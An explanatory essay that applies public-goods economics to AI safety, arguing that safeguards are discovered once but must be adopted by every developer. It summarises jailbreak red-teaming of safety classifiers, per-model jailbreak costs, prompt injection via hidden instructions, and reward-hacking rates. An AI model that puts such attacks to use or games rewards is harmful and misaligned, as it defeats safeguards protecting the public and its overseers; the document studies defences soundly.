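# AI Safety as a Two-Stage Public Good: Discovery by One, Adoption by All

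## Why one discovery does not protect everyone

AI safety is the field that looks for ways to keep AI models from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a model pursues something its makers never intended. A safety technique protects people only after someone discovers it and the companies that build AI models adopt it. One laboratory can make the discovery for the whole world. But every company needs to adopt the technique, at least for dangers where a malicious person can choose which company's model to use, because that person will choose a model without it. Economists have terms for goods like this, and writers on AI governance have borrowed some of them.

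Safeguards against misuse are a recent example. Chatbots refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a chemical weapon, and some users try to get round the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most of the requests in a dangerous domain, so it in effect removes the model's safeguards. In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a defence in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate training examples from the rules, and trained two filters on the examples. One filter checks the user's prompt. The other scores the answer as the model produces it, and cuts the answer off if the harmfulness score crosses a threshold.

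The team then invited 405 people to break a prototype, with bounties of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues tested a more usable version, with automated attacks instead of human testers. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from its training, while the same model without filters blocked 14%. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, presented a stronger design that needed much less computing power to run.

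The defence existed, and competitors could read about it. In July 2026, eighteen months after the first paper, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported no universal jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 448 on xAI's Grok 4.5. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $278 on Gemini and about $58 on Grok. FAR.AI spent over $14,200 on the other two models without finding any. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers' deployed systems already defend against.

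The result does not prove that xAI or Google considered Anthropic's filters and rejected them, because an attack test records which attacks succeed, not which published methods a developer decided against. FAR.AI also left out the more complex and expensive attacks, did not measure how useful the extracted answers would be to a real attacker, and calculated costs for someone using FAR.AI's own tools. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may well fail against harder attacks. But the gap between the models is more than a hundredfold, and it would take a lot of measurement error to erase it.

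### Public goods and three ways of adding them up

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. A stable climate is the usual example. Fish in the open ocean are not a public good because once one boat catches a fish, no other boat can. A satellite network is not one either because the operator can shut out people who do not pay. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If everyone does this, too little of the good gets made.

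That much leaves open how separate contributions combine into the total that everyone receives, which is the job of an aggregation rule. Economists traditionally assumed a plain sum. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set two other rules beside it. Write $x_i$ for the contribution of person $i$ and $X$ for the amount of the good that everyone gets:

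- The sum, $X = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$. Volunteers pick up litter in a park, and the amount they clear is the total of what each one picks up.
- The minimum, $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A convoy that stays together crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship. A good that follows this rule is a weakest-link good.
- The maximum, $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. In four-ball golf each pair counts only the better of its two scores on a hole. A good that follows this rule is a best-shot good.

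Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways a city's defense can depend on its builders' work. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total work, or on the height of its lowest point if attackers can choose where to climb. If the city has several walls, one behind another, perhaps only the highest matters.

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of the minimum rule, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so anyone who builds two metres higher than their neighbour gets no protection from the extra height.

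FAR.AI's figures give very different pictures of overall protection depending on whether we use the sum, the maximum or the minimum of what each developer contributes. A crude measure of that contribution is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is at least $14,200 for Anthropic, at least $14,200 for OpenAI, $278 for Google and $58 for xAI. The sum is at least $28,736 and the maximum at least $14,200, which both seem fairly reassuring, but the minimum is $58. An attacker who can use any of the four models and has no preference among them needs to spend only the minimum. If Anthropic doubled its figure, the sum would rise by about half, but this attacker's cost would stay the same. If xAI matched Google's figure, the attacker's cost would nearly quintuple.

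There are also cases between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier paper, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight: $X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the sum, while a weight of 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the rest gives the minimum. If the weights fall off gradually, the least careful contributor matters most but the others still matter somewhat. Some AI risks could work this way, since an attacker might know only one or two models well, or might need a capability that the weakly guarded model lacks.

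### Who pays under each rule

Varian models how much effort self-interested contributors make. Suppose person $i$ gains $v_i$ if the system holds and makes effort $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit. The expected payoff is $v_iP(X) - c_ix_i$, where $P(X)$ is the probability that the system holds. Working alone, person $i$ adds effort until the expected gain from one more unit equals its cost, so that $v_iP'(x_i) = c_i$. People who gain more relative to their costs therefore make more effort.

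Under the sum rule, the person who would stop latest ends up doing all the work and everybody else free rides. Varian finds the same for the maximum. Under the minimum rule the person who would stop earliest decides the outcome, since nobody gets anything for effort beyond that point. (Everyone might also settle at some lower level, even zero, because matching a partner's feeble effort is always the best available reply. Varian takes the highest of these outcomes to be the likely one.)

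Varian shows that when contributing is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the minimum rule. A larger group is more likely to include someone who can contribute very easily, and also someone who finds it very hard. Applied to AI, this means that an extra developer makes safety techniques more likely to be found but less likely to be adopted by everyone.

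Strictly speaking, there is no free riding under the minimum rule, because an islander who builds nothing gets flooded along with the neighbours. In a textbook game that Brooks reproduces, two people can each pay 1, and each receives 2 only if both pay. Each gains 1 if both pay, but a player who pays alone loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore has good reason to pay when confident that the other will. The arrangement fails when a player doubts that the other will pay, or when the benefit is not worth the payment to one of them.

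Brooks does not think the island example supports the theory economists have based on it. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. The more nervous one can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. This costs more because the dyke is longer, but it keeps the land dry whatever the neighbour does. The minimum rule therefore holds only where people cannot protect themselves separately.

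That objection applies quite directly to AI. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads, and the victim is usually whoever is running the model. The testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such weaknesses in December 2026. It also does private evaluations for AI laboratories, but says it pays for its public ones itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A business worried about this can protect itself by buying access to Argon, and then largely stop caring about Nemotron. Nobody can protect themselves this way against a stranger who uses the least guarded model to plan a chemical attack.

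The weakest developer can also differ from one hazard to another, so one has to take the minimum separately for each. Google's models did best on prompt injection, but on reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, iAfrica reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Discovery, then adoption

The Anthropic case involves two of these rules, one after the other. In the discovery stage, someone pays to find a safety technique that works. This stage is close to a best-shot good, because once one team has a good filter design, a second team's worse design adds little. In the adoption stage, each developer decides whether to use a known technique. For misuse of the kind FAR.AI tested, this stage is close to a weakest-link good. Smallpox was similar, because the vaccine had to be invented only once but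 the virus could spread again from any country where it survived.

The players are the frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Universities and nonprofits can also make discoveries, but only developers can adopt them. The alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up in money, time or model performance by using a safety technique. For the first usable version of Anthropic's filters, it was 23.7% more computing to run the model. A holdout is a developer that does not adopt a technique the others use. In Varian's terms, a holdout has a low ratio of $v$ to $c$, because it would bear all of its own alignment tax but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

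A discovery becomes a public good only to the extent that the discoverer shares it. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their system for security reasons, so a rival has to reconstruct parts of it. Discoveries also become outdated. When Cunningham and colleagues returned to the earlier design, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries, which led to the second paper. A developer that adopted the 2025 filters and then stopped following the research would have fallen behind by 2026, even if it had never refused to adopt a safeguard.

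Open-weight models, whose developers release the trained model for anyone to download, make adoption harder still. A filter that runs alongside the model on the developer's servers is not included in the download. Anyone who runs a copy would have to install one, and a malicious user has no reason to. Researchers say that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If they are right, the weakest point in everyone's protection may increasingly be one that no developer can strengthen after release.

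### Earlier uses of these ideas for AI

Most writing that applies public-goods theory to AI goes no further than free riding. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) calls AI safety a public good and argues that developers will be tempted to free ride on training data that makes models safer, and to cut corners to win market share. It concedes that this depends on how customers respond to safer products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, blames free riding for systematic underinvestment in safety. Both arguments fit the discovery stage, but they do less to explain why a developer has not adopted a working defence it could copy from a published paper.

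Some authors did recognise that the aggregation rule matters. In a primer on collective action, summarised in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum argue that the difficulty of cooperation depends partly on whether a good requires one actor's efforts or some combination of several actors' efforts. FAR.AI subtitled its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". This is the minimum rule, which is right about attackers who can choose among models but too strong as a claim about AI risk in general.

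Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report from researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions. They match each of the three rules to a kind of safety work. They classify shared standards for safety assessment as aggregate effort, and compare them to the regulation of ozone-destroying chemicals. They treat basic safety capacity and monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as weakest-link, by analogy with disease surveillance. They classify technical breakthroughs, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, as single best shot. They also warn that safety work and capability work are hard to separate, since better tools for seeing inside a model, for example, may help people build more powerful and riskier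 ones.

Blomquist and colleagues list these as three separate approaches. They expect policymakers to select and combine them, but they do not describe a sequence in which every developer must adopt what a best-shot search finds. They come closest in the best-shot entry, where they hope that a breakthrough "could be widely implemented" and advise making sure that solutions can be distributed globally. Distribution is easier than adoption. Anthropic's paper was distributed very widely, yet eighteen months later two of the four leading models that FAR.AI tested were still vulnerable to attacks that other developers knew how to stop.

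*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to a two-stage view, though without the economics. Although it is mainly a list of proposed research, it describes many recent AI incidents as preventable with existing methods and concludes that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them.

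## How people behave in each stage taken alone

### Paying for a discovery

Suppose five companies would all benefit from a new safety technique, and any one of them could pay to develop it. Each would rather another company paid. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation as a game in which each of $n$ players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay a cost $F$. Everyone gains $B$, which is larger than $F$, if at least one player pays, and nothing otherwise. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of commuters who drive past a broken traffic light. If they all expect someone else to phone the authorities, nobody does.

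In the volunteer's dilemma, a player does best to volunteer only if nobody else will. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The game has $n$ equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, one for each possible volunteer. But as Diekmann (1993) noted, players usually can't reach any of these without coordinating, because nothing in the game determines who should volunteer.

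If the players are all alike and can't talk, the natural equilibrium to look at is the one where they all pay with the same probability. Let $q$ be the probability that a given player does not pay. A player who pays gets $B - F$ for certain. A player who doesn't pay gets $B$ unless all $n-1$ others also hold back, which is worth $B(1 - q^{n-1})$ on average. These two amounts must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. Therefore

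$$q = (F/B)^{1/(n-1)}$$

and the chance that nobody pays is $q^n = (F/B)^{n/(n-1)}$. When the cost is 30% of the benefit, the formula gives these results:

| Players | Chance that a given player pays | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | Two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 38% | 36% |

Adding players makes it more likely that nobody acts. Each player's average payoff is only $B - F$, the same as if they paid the full cost themselves, so no player gains on average from having four other potential payers.

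The last column of the table shows the opposite failure, duplicated effort. Two or more companies each pay $F$ for a technique that one payment would have bought, and tie up researchers who could have worked on something else. With five players, duplication is more common than nobody paying. Eliminating duplication doesn't eliminate inaction, though. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, studied a version where several people can volunteer anonymously but only one has to pay, and found that larger groups are still more likely to end up with no volunteer. Duplication is also pure waste only if paying guarantees success, as in Diekmann's game. If each research project has an independent 30% chance of working, five projects have an 83% chance of at least one success.

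Real people do better than the formula predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, ran the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium implies. But outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, while the equilibrium implies they should become more common. Goeree and colleagues can account for this with a model that adds some randomness to people's choices. The rise from 9% to 22% therefore describes perfectly calculating players and is not a forecast for AI research.

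Some people also like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave everyone but one unlucky member a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could volunteer to give up $1 in some sessions, or $4 in others, so that the unlucky member got paid too. Only the first volunteer had to pay. A subject who only wanted the unlucky member to be paid would do best to wait until the last moment in case somebody else volunteered. Yet between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible instant. The share was lowest when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and highest when it cost $1 and the experimenters publicly identified the donor.

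Even if only 15% of people are like this, a group of ten will include at least one of them about 80% of the time. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such volunteers are enough to overcome free riding "unless widespread participation is needed". This describes the difference between the two stages of AI safety quite well. A few enthusiastic researchers may be enough to discover a technique, but they can't adopt it on behalf of a company that doesn't want it.

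Companies also differ from one another, as players can in Varian's model. The player who ends up doing all the work in that model still does too little, because they stop when another unit of effort is no longer worth it to them, ignoring its value to everyone else. If the players are identical, adding more of them raises the amount of effort that would be best for the group but not the amount they make. The work may also fall to a player with a lot at stake even though another could do it more easily.

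Varian finds that when only the best effort counts, taking turns never produces more reliability than moving simultaneously, and sometimes produces less. It can produce less when the first player cares a lot about the outcome, but only slightly more than the second player does. The first player can then visibly do nothing and leave the job to the second, who will do it less thoroughly.

### Matching the lowest contributor

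Under the minimum rule, your best reply is to contribute either $m$, the lowest contribution among the other players, or $\bar{x}$, the level you would choose if you could set everyone's contribution, including your own, whichever is smaller. Contributing more than $m$ costs you money and adds no protection. Contributing less than $m$ saves you money but lowers everyone's protection, including yours, so you only want to do it if $m$ is higher than $\bar{x}$.

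*Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) proves that every common level of contribution, from zero up to the smallest $\bar{x}$ in the group, is therefore an equilibrium. All the players would prefer the highest of these levels, but if everyone expects zero, everyone contributes zero.

A simplified version shows how much this depends on confidence. Suppose each player either adopts a technique at a cost of $F$ or doesn't, and everyone gains $B$ only if all of them adopt. If each of the others will adopt with probability $p$, independently, then adopting is worth $Bp^{n-1} - F$ on average. It pays to adopt when

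$$p > (F/B)^{1/(n-1)}$$

The right-hand side is the same expression as in the volunteer's dilemma, and it equals 74% with five players and a cost that is 30% of the benefit. A company should contribute to discovery only if it thinks each of the others is at least 74% likely not to contribute, and to adoption only if it thinks each of the others is at least 74% likely to contribute. Learning that a competitor is working hard on safety therefore gives a company less reason to contribute to discovery and more reason to contribute to adoption.

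Varian shows how much the players lose in the adoption stage. If they are identical and reach the highest equilibrium, they lose nothing, because that equilibrium is also best for the group. If they value the system equally but have different costs, the best level for the group depends on their average cost, while the level they reach depends on the highest cost, so the loss comes from the gap between the two. However, Varian counts only benefits to the players. Most of the people whom a dangerous AI model could hurt don't work for an AI developer, so even identical developers could settle on too little safety.

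Taking turns helps in the adoption stage, unlike in the discovery stage. If the second player can see what the first did, the first knows that the second will match them up to a point, and has no reason to contribute less than that. Varian finds that only the highest equilibrium then remains. This suggests that a developer who adopts a technique early and visibly can do some good even before anyone else follows.

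Under the minimum rule, making every player pay for the damage when the system fails does not generally produce the right level of effort. Varian's alternative is a negligence rule, where a court sets a standard of care and only players who fell below it pay. The standard also gives everyone a level to aim for, which helps when the main difficulty is guessing what others will do.

Another option is to help the player with the highest costs. In Barbieri and Malueg (2019), *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, players know their own costs but not each other's. Everyone benefits even if only one player's costs are likely to fall. Barbieri and Malueg suggest transferring technology between players and letting them talk beforehand, but give examples where each achieves nothing.

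### When partial adoption helps a little

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study softer versions of the minimum and maximum rules. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but contributions above it still help. Their examples include pest control and protection against computer viruses on a network. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones still add something. For example, having both Salk's and Sabin's polio vaccines was better than having only one.

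Softening the minimum rule gives an early adopter some return on its money, but it can also bring back free riding. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two players can each contribute zero, one or two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute two units, each gets a payoff of 4. But either player can cut back to one unit and get 4.5, which leaves the other with 2.5. The other player then does best by contributing nothing, which raises its payoff to 3 and lowers the first player's to 1. They stop there, although both were better off when each contributed two units.

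This depends on how quickly the benefits diminish. In another example, where a lone contribution achieves less and matching it achieves more, it is an equilibrium for both players to contribute two units. So if partial adoption of an AI safety technique gives substantial protection, reassuring developers that others will adopt it may not be enough, because a developer might then decide that the world is already safe enough without its own adoption.

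Softening the maximum rule, so that smaller contributions also count, can improve the outcome. In Arce and Sandler's better-shot example, the equilibria where one player contributes two units and the other contributes one are better than those where the second player contributes nothing. So a second laboratory with a smaller research programme can be worth having.

### Experiments with the minimum rule

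In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987; journal version 1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three basic rules on pairs of players, expecting the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. The results strongly confirmed this when the players moved in turn. Players who chose simultaneously got only part of the way towards the best outcome.

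Larger groups were much worse at this. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round a player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's *lowest* effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round the players learned the lowest effort and usually nothing else.

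*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that players' choices were widely spread at first but fell quickly, with 72% at the lowest effort within ten rounds. The players understood the game, since 84% chose the highest effort immediately when the experimenters made effort free, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds.

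Yet when the experimenters put players into fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend. A good part of the fixed pairs' success comes from each player needing to be sure of only one other person. A player choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will too. That requires being 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of fifteen others.

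Crawford adds that high effort is hard to sustain in a large group, because a single player who slips makes low effort the better choice for everyone else. In a related experiment, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, so a single slip no longer had this effect. Groups of nine settled near whatever their first median was.

All of these players knew exactly how effort turned into money, whereas nobody knows how much protection AI safeguards need to provide. FAR.AI could put a price on breaking each model, but nobody knows what price would make a terrorist give up. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested this kind of uncertainty on groups of ten university students in Vienna.

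Each student had 20 tokens, worth €6 in all, and could contribute any number of them. Every token contributed paid five cents to each member of the group. The group also had to reach a threshold, and if it failed, every member lost €15. Under the minimum rule each student had to reach the threshold individually, while under the sum rule only the group's total counted. The threshold was either known in advance (15 tokens each, or 150 in total) or drawn at random from a range. Before choosing, the students announced how much they intended to give, but nothing held them to it. These were the average chances of success:

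| Threshold per person | Everyone must reach it | Only the total counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

When the threshold was known, 99% of the students under the minimum rule gave at least 15 tokens. When it was very uncertain, the average contribution hardly changed, but 5% of the students gave nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten will include at least one person who gives nothing, and 40% of the groups did in fact have no chance of success. Under the sum rule, other members could make up for a low contributor.

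The announcements helped a lot when the threshold was known. Under the minimum rule, 30% of groups succeeded in an earlier round without announcements, and 90% succeeded with them. When the threshold was most uncertain, success rose from 2% to 15%. If AI developers are in a similar position, voluntary promises are worth having but are unlikely to be enough unless someone also sets a clear standard.

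Each version had only eight to ten groups, and the sum-rule results conflict with Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier finding that uncertainty cut success under that rule from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their students kept promises more often, or that practice rounds in the earlier experiments made a difference, but they can't say for sure. The collapse under the minimum rule is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence that uncertainty does no harm under the sum rule is much weaker.

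### From students to companies

The percentages from these experiments certainly won't carry over to AI companies deciding whether to spend millions. The players were undergraduates, and in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment their possible earnings for a typical two-hour session ranged from $5.74 to $35.30. The reason that large groups struggle still applies to companies, because it is mostly arithmetic. Even a rich or clever player who gets a return only if fifteen others all do their part needs to be very sure that they will.

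Experience seems to help. *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure? (2006)* compared undergraduates with executive MBA students, who had at least ten years of work experience and earned over $120,000 a year on average. Both groups played managers trying to rescue a team stuck at low effort. The executives succeeded significantly faster because they more often used the kind of message that also worked best for the undergraduates. Leading AI developers have other advantages. There are only a handful of them, they deal with each other for years, and they can see some of what the others do. This makes them more like van Huyck's fixed pairs than like a group of sixteen strangers who don't communicate.

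Other differences point the opposite way. Cost matters even at tiny stakes. In Bergstrom and colleagues' anonymous sessions, the share of people who refused to help even as the only possible donor rose from 21% to 40% when the price of helping rose from $1 to $4. The students also weren't competing with each other, whereas an AI developer might win customers when a rival spends money on the common good.

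The biggest difference between the experiment and AI development is who bears the loss from failure. Carlsson's students each lost €15 if their group failed, more than twice the value of all their tokens, so nearly all of them had good reason to want the group to succeed. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it might refuse to adopt a technique even if it were certain that everyone else would.

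## A model that joins discovery and adoption

A company deciding whether to fund safety research has to guess what its competitors will do with the results. If even one of them ignores the results, the research may achieve very little. The one-stage games can't represent this problem, because the volunteer's dilemma covers only discovery and the minimum-rule games cover only adoption. A game with both stages shows how the prospects for adoption affect the incentive for discovery.

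### The game

The following game is an illustration made for this text, not a published model, and its numbers are arbitrary. There are five developers.

- In the discovery stage, one of them can pay $F = 30$ to develop a technique, which has a probability $q = 0.5$ of working. (In the volunteer's dilemma, $q$ was the probability of not paying.)
- In the adoption stage, each developer $i$, including the discoverer, can adopt the technique at a cost of $c_i$. They all choose at the same time, before anyone knows whether the technique works. Each gains $B = 100$ if it works and all five have adopted it, and nothing otherwise.

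The discoverer can't choose sensibly without predicting what will happen in the adoption stage, so we solve the game backwards, starting with that stage.

Suppose every developer's adoption cost is 10. A developer that expects the other four to adopt gains $0.5 \times 100 - 10 = 40$ on average by adopting too. If it expects even one of them to refuse, it loses 10 by adopting. So "all adopt" and "none adopt" are both equilibria, as in the one-stage games. The research cost $F$ makes no difference because the discoverer has already spent it.

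At the discovery stage, if the discoverer expects everyone to adopt, searching is worth 40 and costs 30, so it searches. If it expects nobody to adopt, searching is worth nothing, so it keeps its money. The game can therefore end with both discovery and adoption, or with neither. If it ends with neither, an observer would see only that nobody was doing the research and might conclude that it needed more funding, when the actual problem was that developers expected each other not to adopt the results.

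A higher research cost could prevent even the good outcome. The five developers together gain $5 \times 40 - 30 = 170$, but the discoverer gets only 10 of this. If the research cost 41 instead of 30, the discoverer would not pay for it, even though the group would gain 159 if it did.

If any of the five could do the research, each would prefer to be one of the four that don't. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, with a cost of 30 and a benefit of 40, and the formula for identical players gives a 70% chance that nobody searches. If the developers drew lots instead, each would gain 34 on average, compared with 10 in the volunteer's dilemma. The one that lost the draw would have good reason to search, since it would gain 10 by searching and nothing if nobody did. Arce and Sandler propose arrangements like this for international public goods, where an institution sends signals that let countries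 coordinate on who does what, and each country gains by following them.

### Paying a holdout

Suppose one developer's adoption cost is 60, while the others' is still 10. Even if the other four adopt, this developer would lose 10 on average by joining them, so it refuses. The others then have no reason to adopt, and the discoverer has no reason to do the research.

The other four would gain 160 in total if the holdout adopted, so they can afford to pay it the 10 it needs. If they split this payment equally, each pays 2.50 and keeps 37.50. This is still more than the research cost, so the discoverer searches. A fine of more than 10 for refusing would have the same effect if anyone had the authority to impose it.

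The review *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* separates cases where countries only need confidence in one another from cases like this one, where the world would gain if the last country with the disease eliminated it, but that country would lose. For the latter, it recommends incentives or disincentives aimed at the last country.

The holdout would accept no less than 10, but it can bargain for more. Once the discoverer has done the research, a deal creates a surplus of 150, which is the others' 160 minus the holdout's loss of 10. If the holdout bargains for half of that surplus, it receives 85. The other four pay 21.25 each and keep only 18.75. A discoverer who expects this won't spend 30 on research unless the other three agree to cover its share of the payment. Without the research, the holdout gets nothing. Economists call this a hold-up problem,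 in which one side has to invest before the bargaining starts and the other side can then take much of the return. All five developers would do better by agreeing on a payment beforehand. If the four split it equally, any total between 10 and 40 leaves everyone better off than no research.

It isn't clear how serious hold-up is, even in theory. *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (Rubio, 2015) describes two models in which countries invest in research before negotiating over emissions. Helm and Schmidt (2015) found that early investment makes free riding more attractive. But Hong and Karp (2012) let countries randomise their decision to join an agreement, and found that equilibria with more investment also had more participation and higher welfare.

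Side payments also give every developer a reason to claim that its cost is 60. Arce and Sandler note that players who differ might misrepresent their preferences in this way, but set the problem aside by assuming that all players are alike. A payment is also useless if the holdout takes the money and secretly switches the technique off. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of cooperation problems in health, includes side payments among the remedies for free riding between countries, but adds that they are credible only with monitoring, transparency and perceived fairness.

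In this example, testing the technique beforehand could also win over the holdout, which refuses because it would be paying 60 for a 50% chance of gaining 100. If the test showed that the technique worked, the holdout would be paying 60 for a certain gain of 100, provided the others also adopted, and would need no payment to persuade it. If the test showed that the technique didn't work, all five would save their adoption costs. Some apparent resistance to safety measures may therefore be reasonable doubt about whether they work.

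### How doubt about adoption stops discovery

Suppose again that every adoption cost is 10, but the discoverer is no longer sure the others will adopt. It thinks each of the other four will adopt with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. One company might get a new chief executive who cancels the project, for example, and another might find that the technique doesn't fit its systems.

A 90% chance for each developer sounds good, but the chance that all four adopt is only $0.9^4$, or about 66%. If the discoverer searches and then adopts, it expects

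$$0.9^4 \times 50 - 10 = 22.8$$

before subtracting the cost of the research. This is less than 30, so it doesn't search. Yet the group would gain about 88 on average if it did. The expected benefits to the five developers add up to 164, from which we subtract 46 for adoption and 30 for research.

The same calculation for other probabilities gives these results:

| Chance that each of the others adopts | Discoverer's expected gain before paying 30 | Does it search? | Group's net gain from a search |
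|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.0 | Yes | 170 |
| 95% | 30.7 | Yes, barely | 126 |
| 90% | 22.8 | No | 88 |
| 80% | 10.5 | No | 30 |
| 70% | 2.0 | No | −8 |

Even a small doubt about whether others will adopt a technique can prevent its discovery. If the discoverer got the technique for free, it would adopt it whenever it thought each of the other developers was at least 67% likely to do the same. But it will fund the research only if it is about 95% sure that each of them will adopt. When that probability is between 73% and 95%, the research would benefit the group and the developers would be willing to adopt the result, but the discoverer doesn't do the research.

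Extra developers make this worse. If each of the others still has a 90% chance of adopting, the discoverer expects 30.5 in a group of three, which just covers the research, but only 26.5 in a group of four. So although Varian's model leads us to expect a capable discoverer in a larger group, that discoverer also has less reason to search.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the developers decide independently. If the other four always made the same choice, with a 90% chance that they all adopted and a 10% chance that none did, the discoverer would expect 35 and would search. The discoverer can therefore rely more on companies that copy their competitors than on companies that decide independently, at least if the first company they copy adopts.

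An outside funder could also solve the problem with a small grant. At a 90% chance of adoption, a research grant of a little over 7 would persuade the discoverer to search, and the group's average gain would still be 88 after subtracting the grant. But at 70%, the research isn't worth doing even for the group as a whole, so the money would be better spent on making adoption more likely.

Like Varian's model, these figures leave out the public's benefits, so the true value of a search is higher than the last column implies. They also leave out any customers a developer loses by adopting.

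### Barrett's climate treaties

The closest published models come from climate economics. A clean technology also needs someone to develop it and many countries to use it, and each country would rather leave both jobs to others. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international treaties, examined whether countries could achieve more with two agreements, one to fund research and another to adopt the resulting technology, than with an agreement to cut emissions, such as the Kyoto Protocol.

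Barrett's conclusion was mostly negative, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that adopts the technology pays 1.4 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. No country will adopt alone, since it would pay 1.4 to get 1. If two countries agree to adopt, each gets 2 and pays 1.4, so each gains 0.6. If either leaves, the agreement collapses, so both stay. But a third country gets 2 for free by staying outside and only $3 - 1.4 = 1.6$ by joining, so it stays outside, as do the other seven. The agreement therefore has only two members, although each country would gain 8.6 if all ten adopted.

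In Barrett's model, countries pay for the research before they know who will join the adoption agreement, so each pays its share only if the average benefit it expects is high enough. In the example, the two adopters gain 0.6 each and the other eight gain 2 each, for an average of 1.72. If the research cost 20 in total, or 2 per country, poor prospects for adoption would keep every country from funding it, as they did with the five AI developers.

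Barrett's pessimism has an exception, which Hoel and de Zeeuw (2010) describe as the case of increasing returns, or network externalities. In this case, adoption becomes more attractive to each country as more of the others adopt. For instance, electric cars are more useful where there are many charging stations, and companies build more stations where there are many electric cars.

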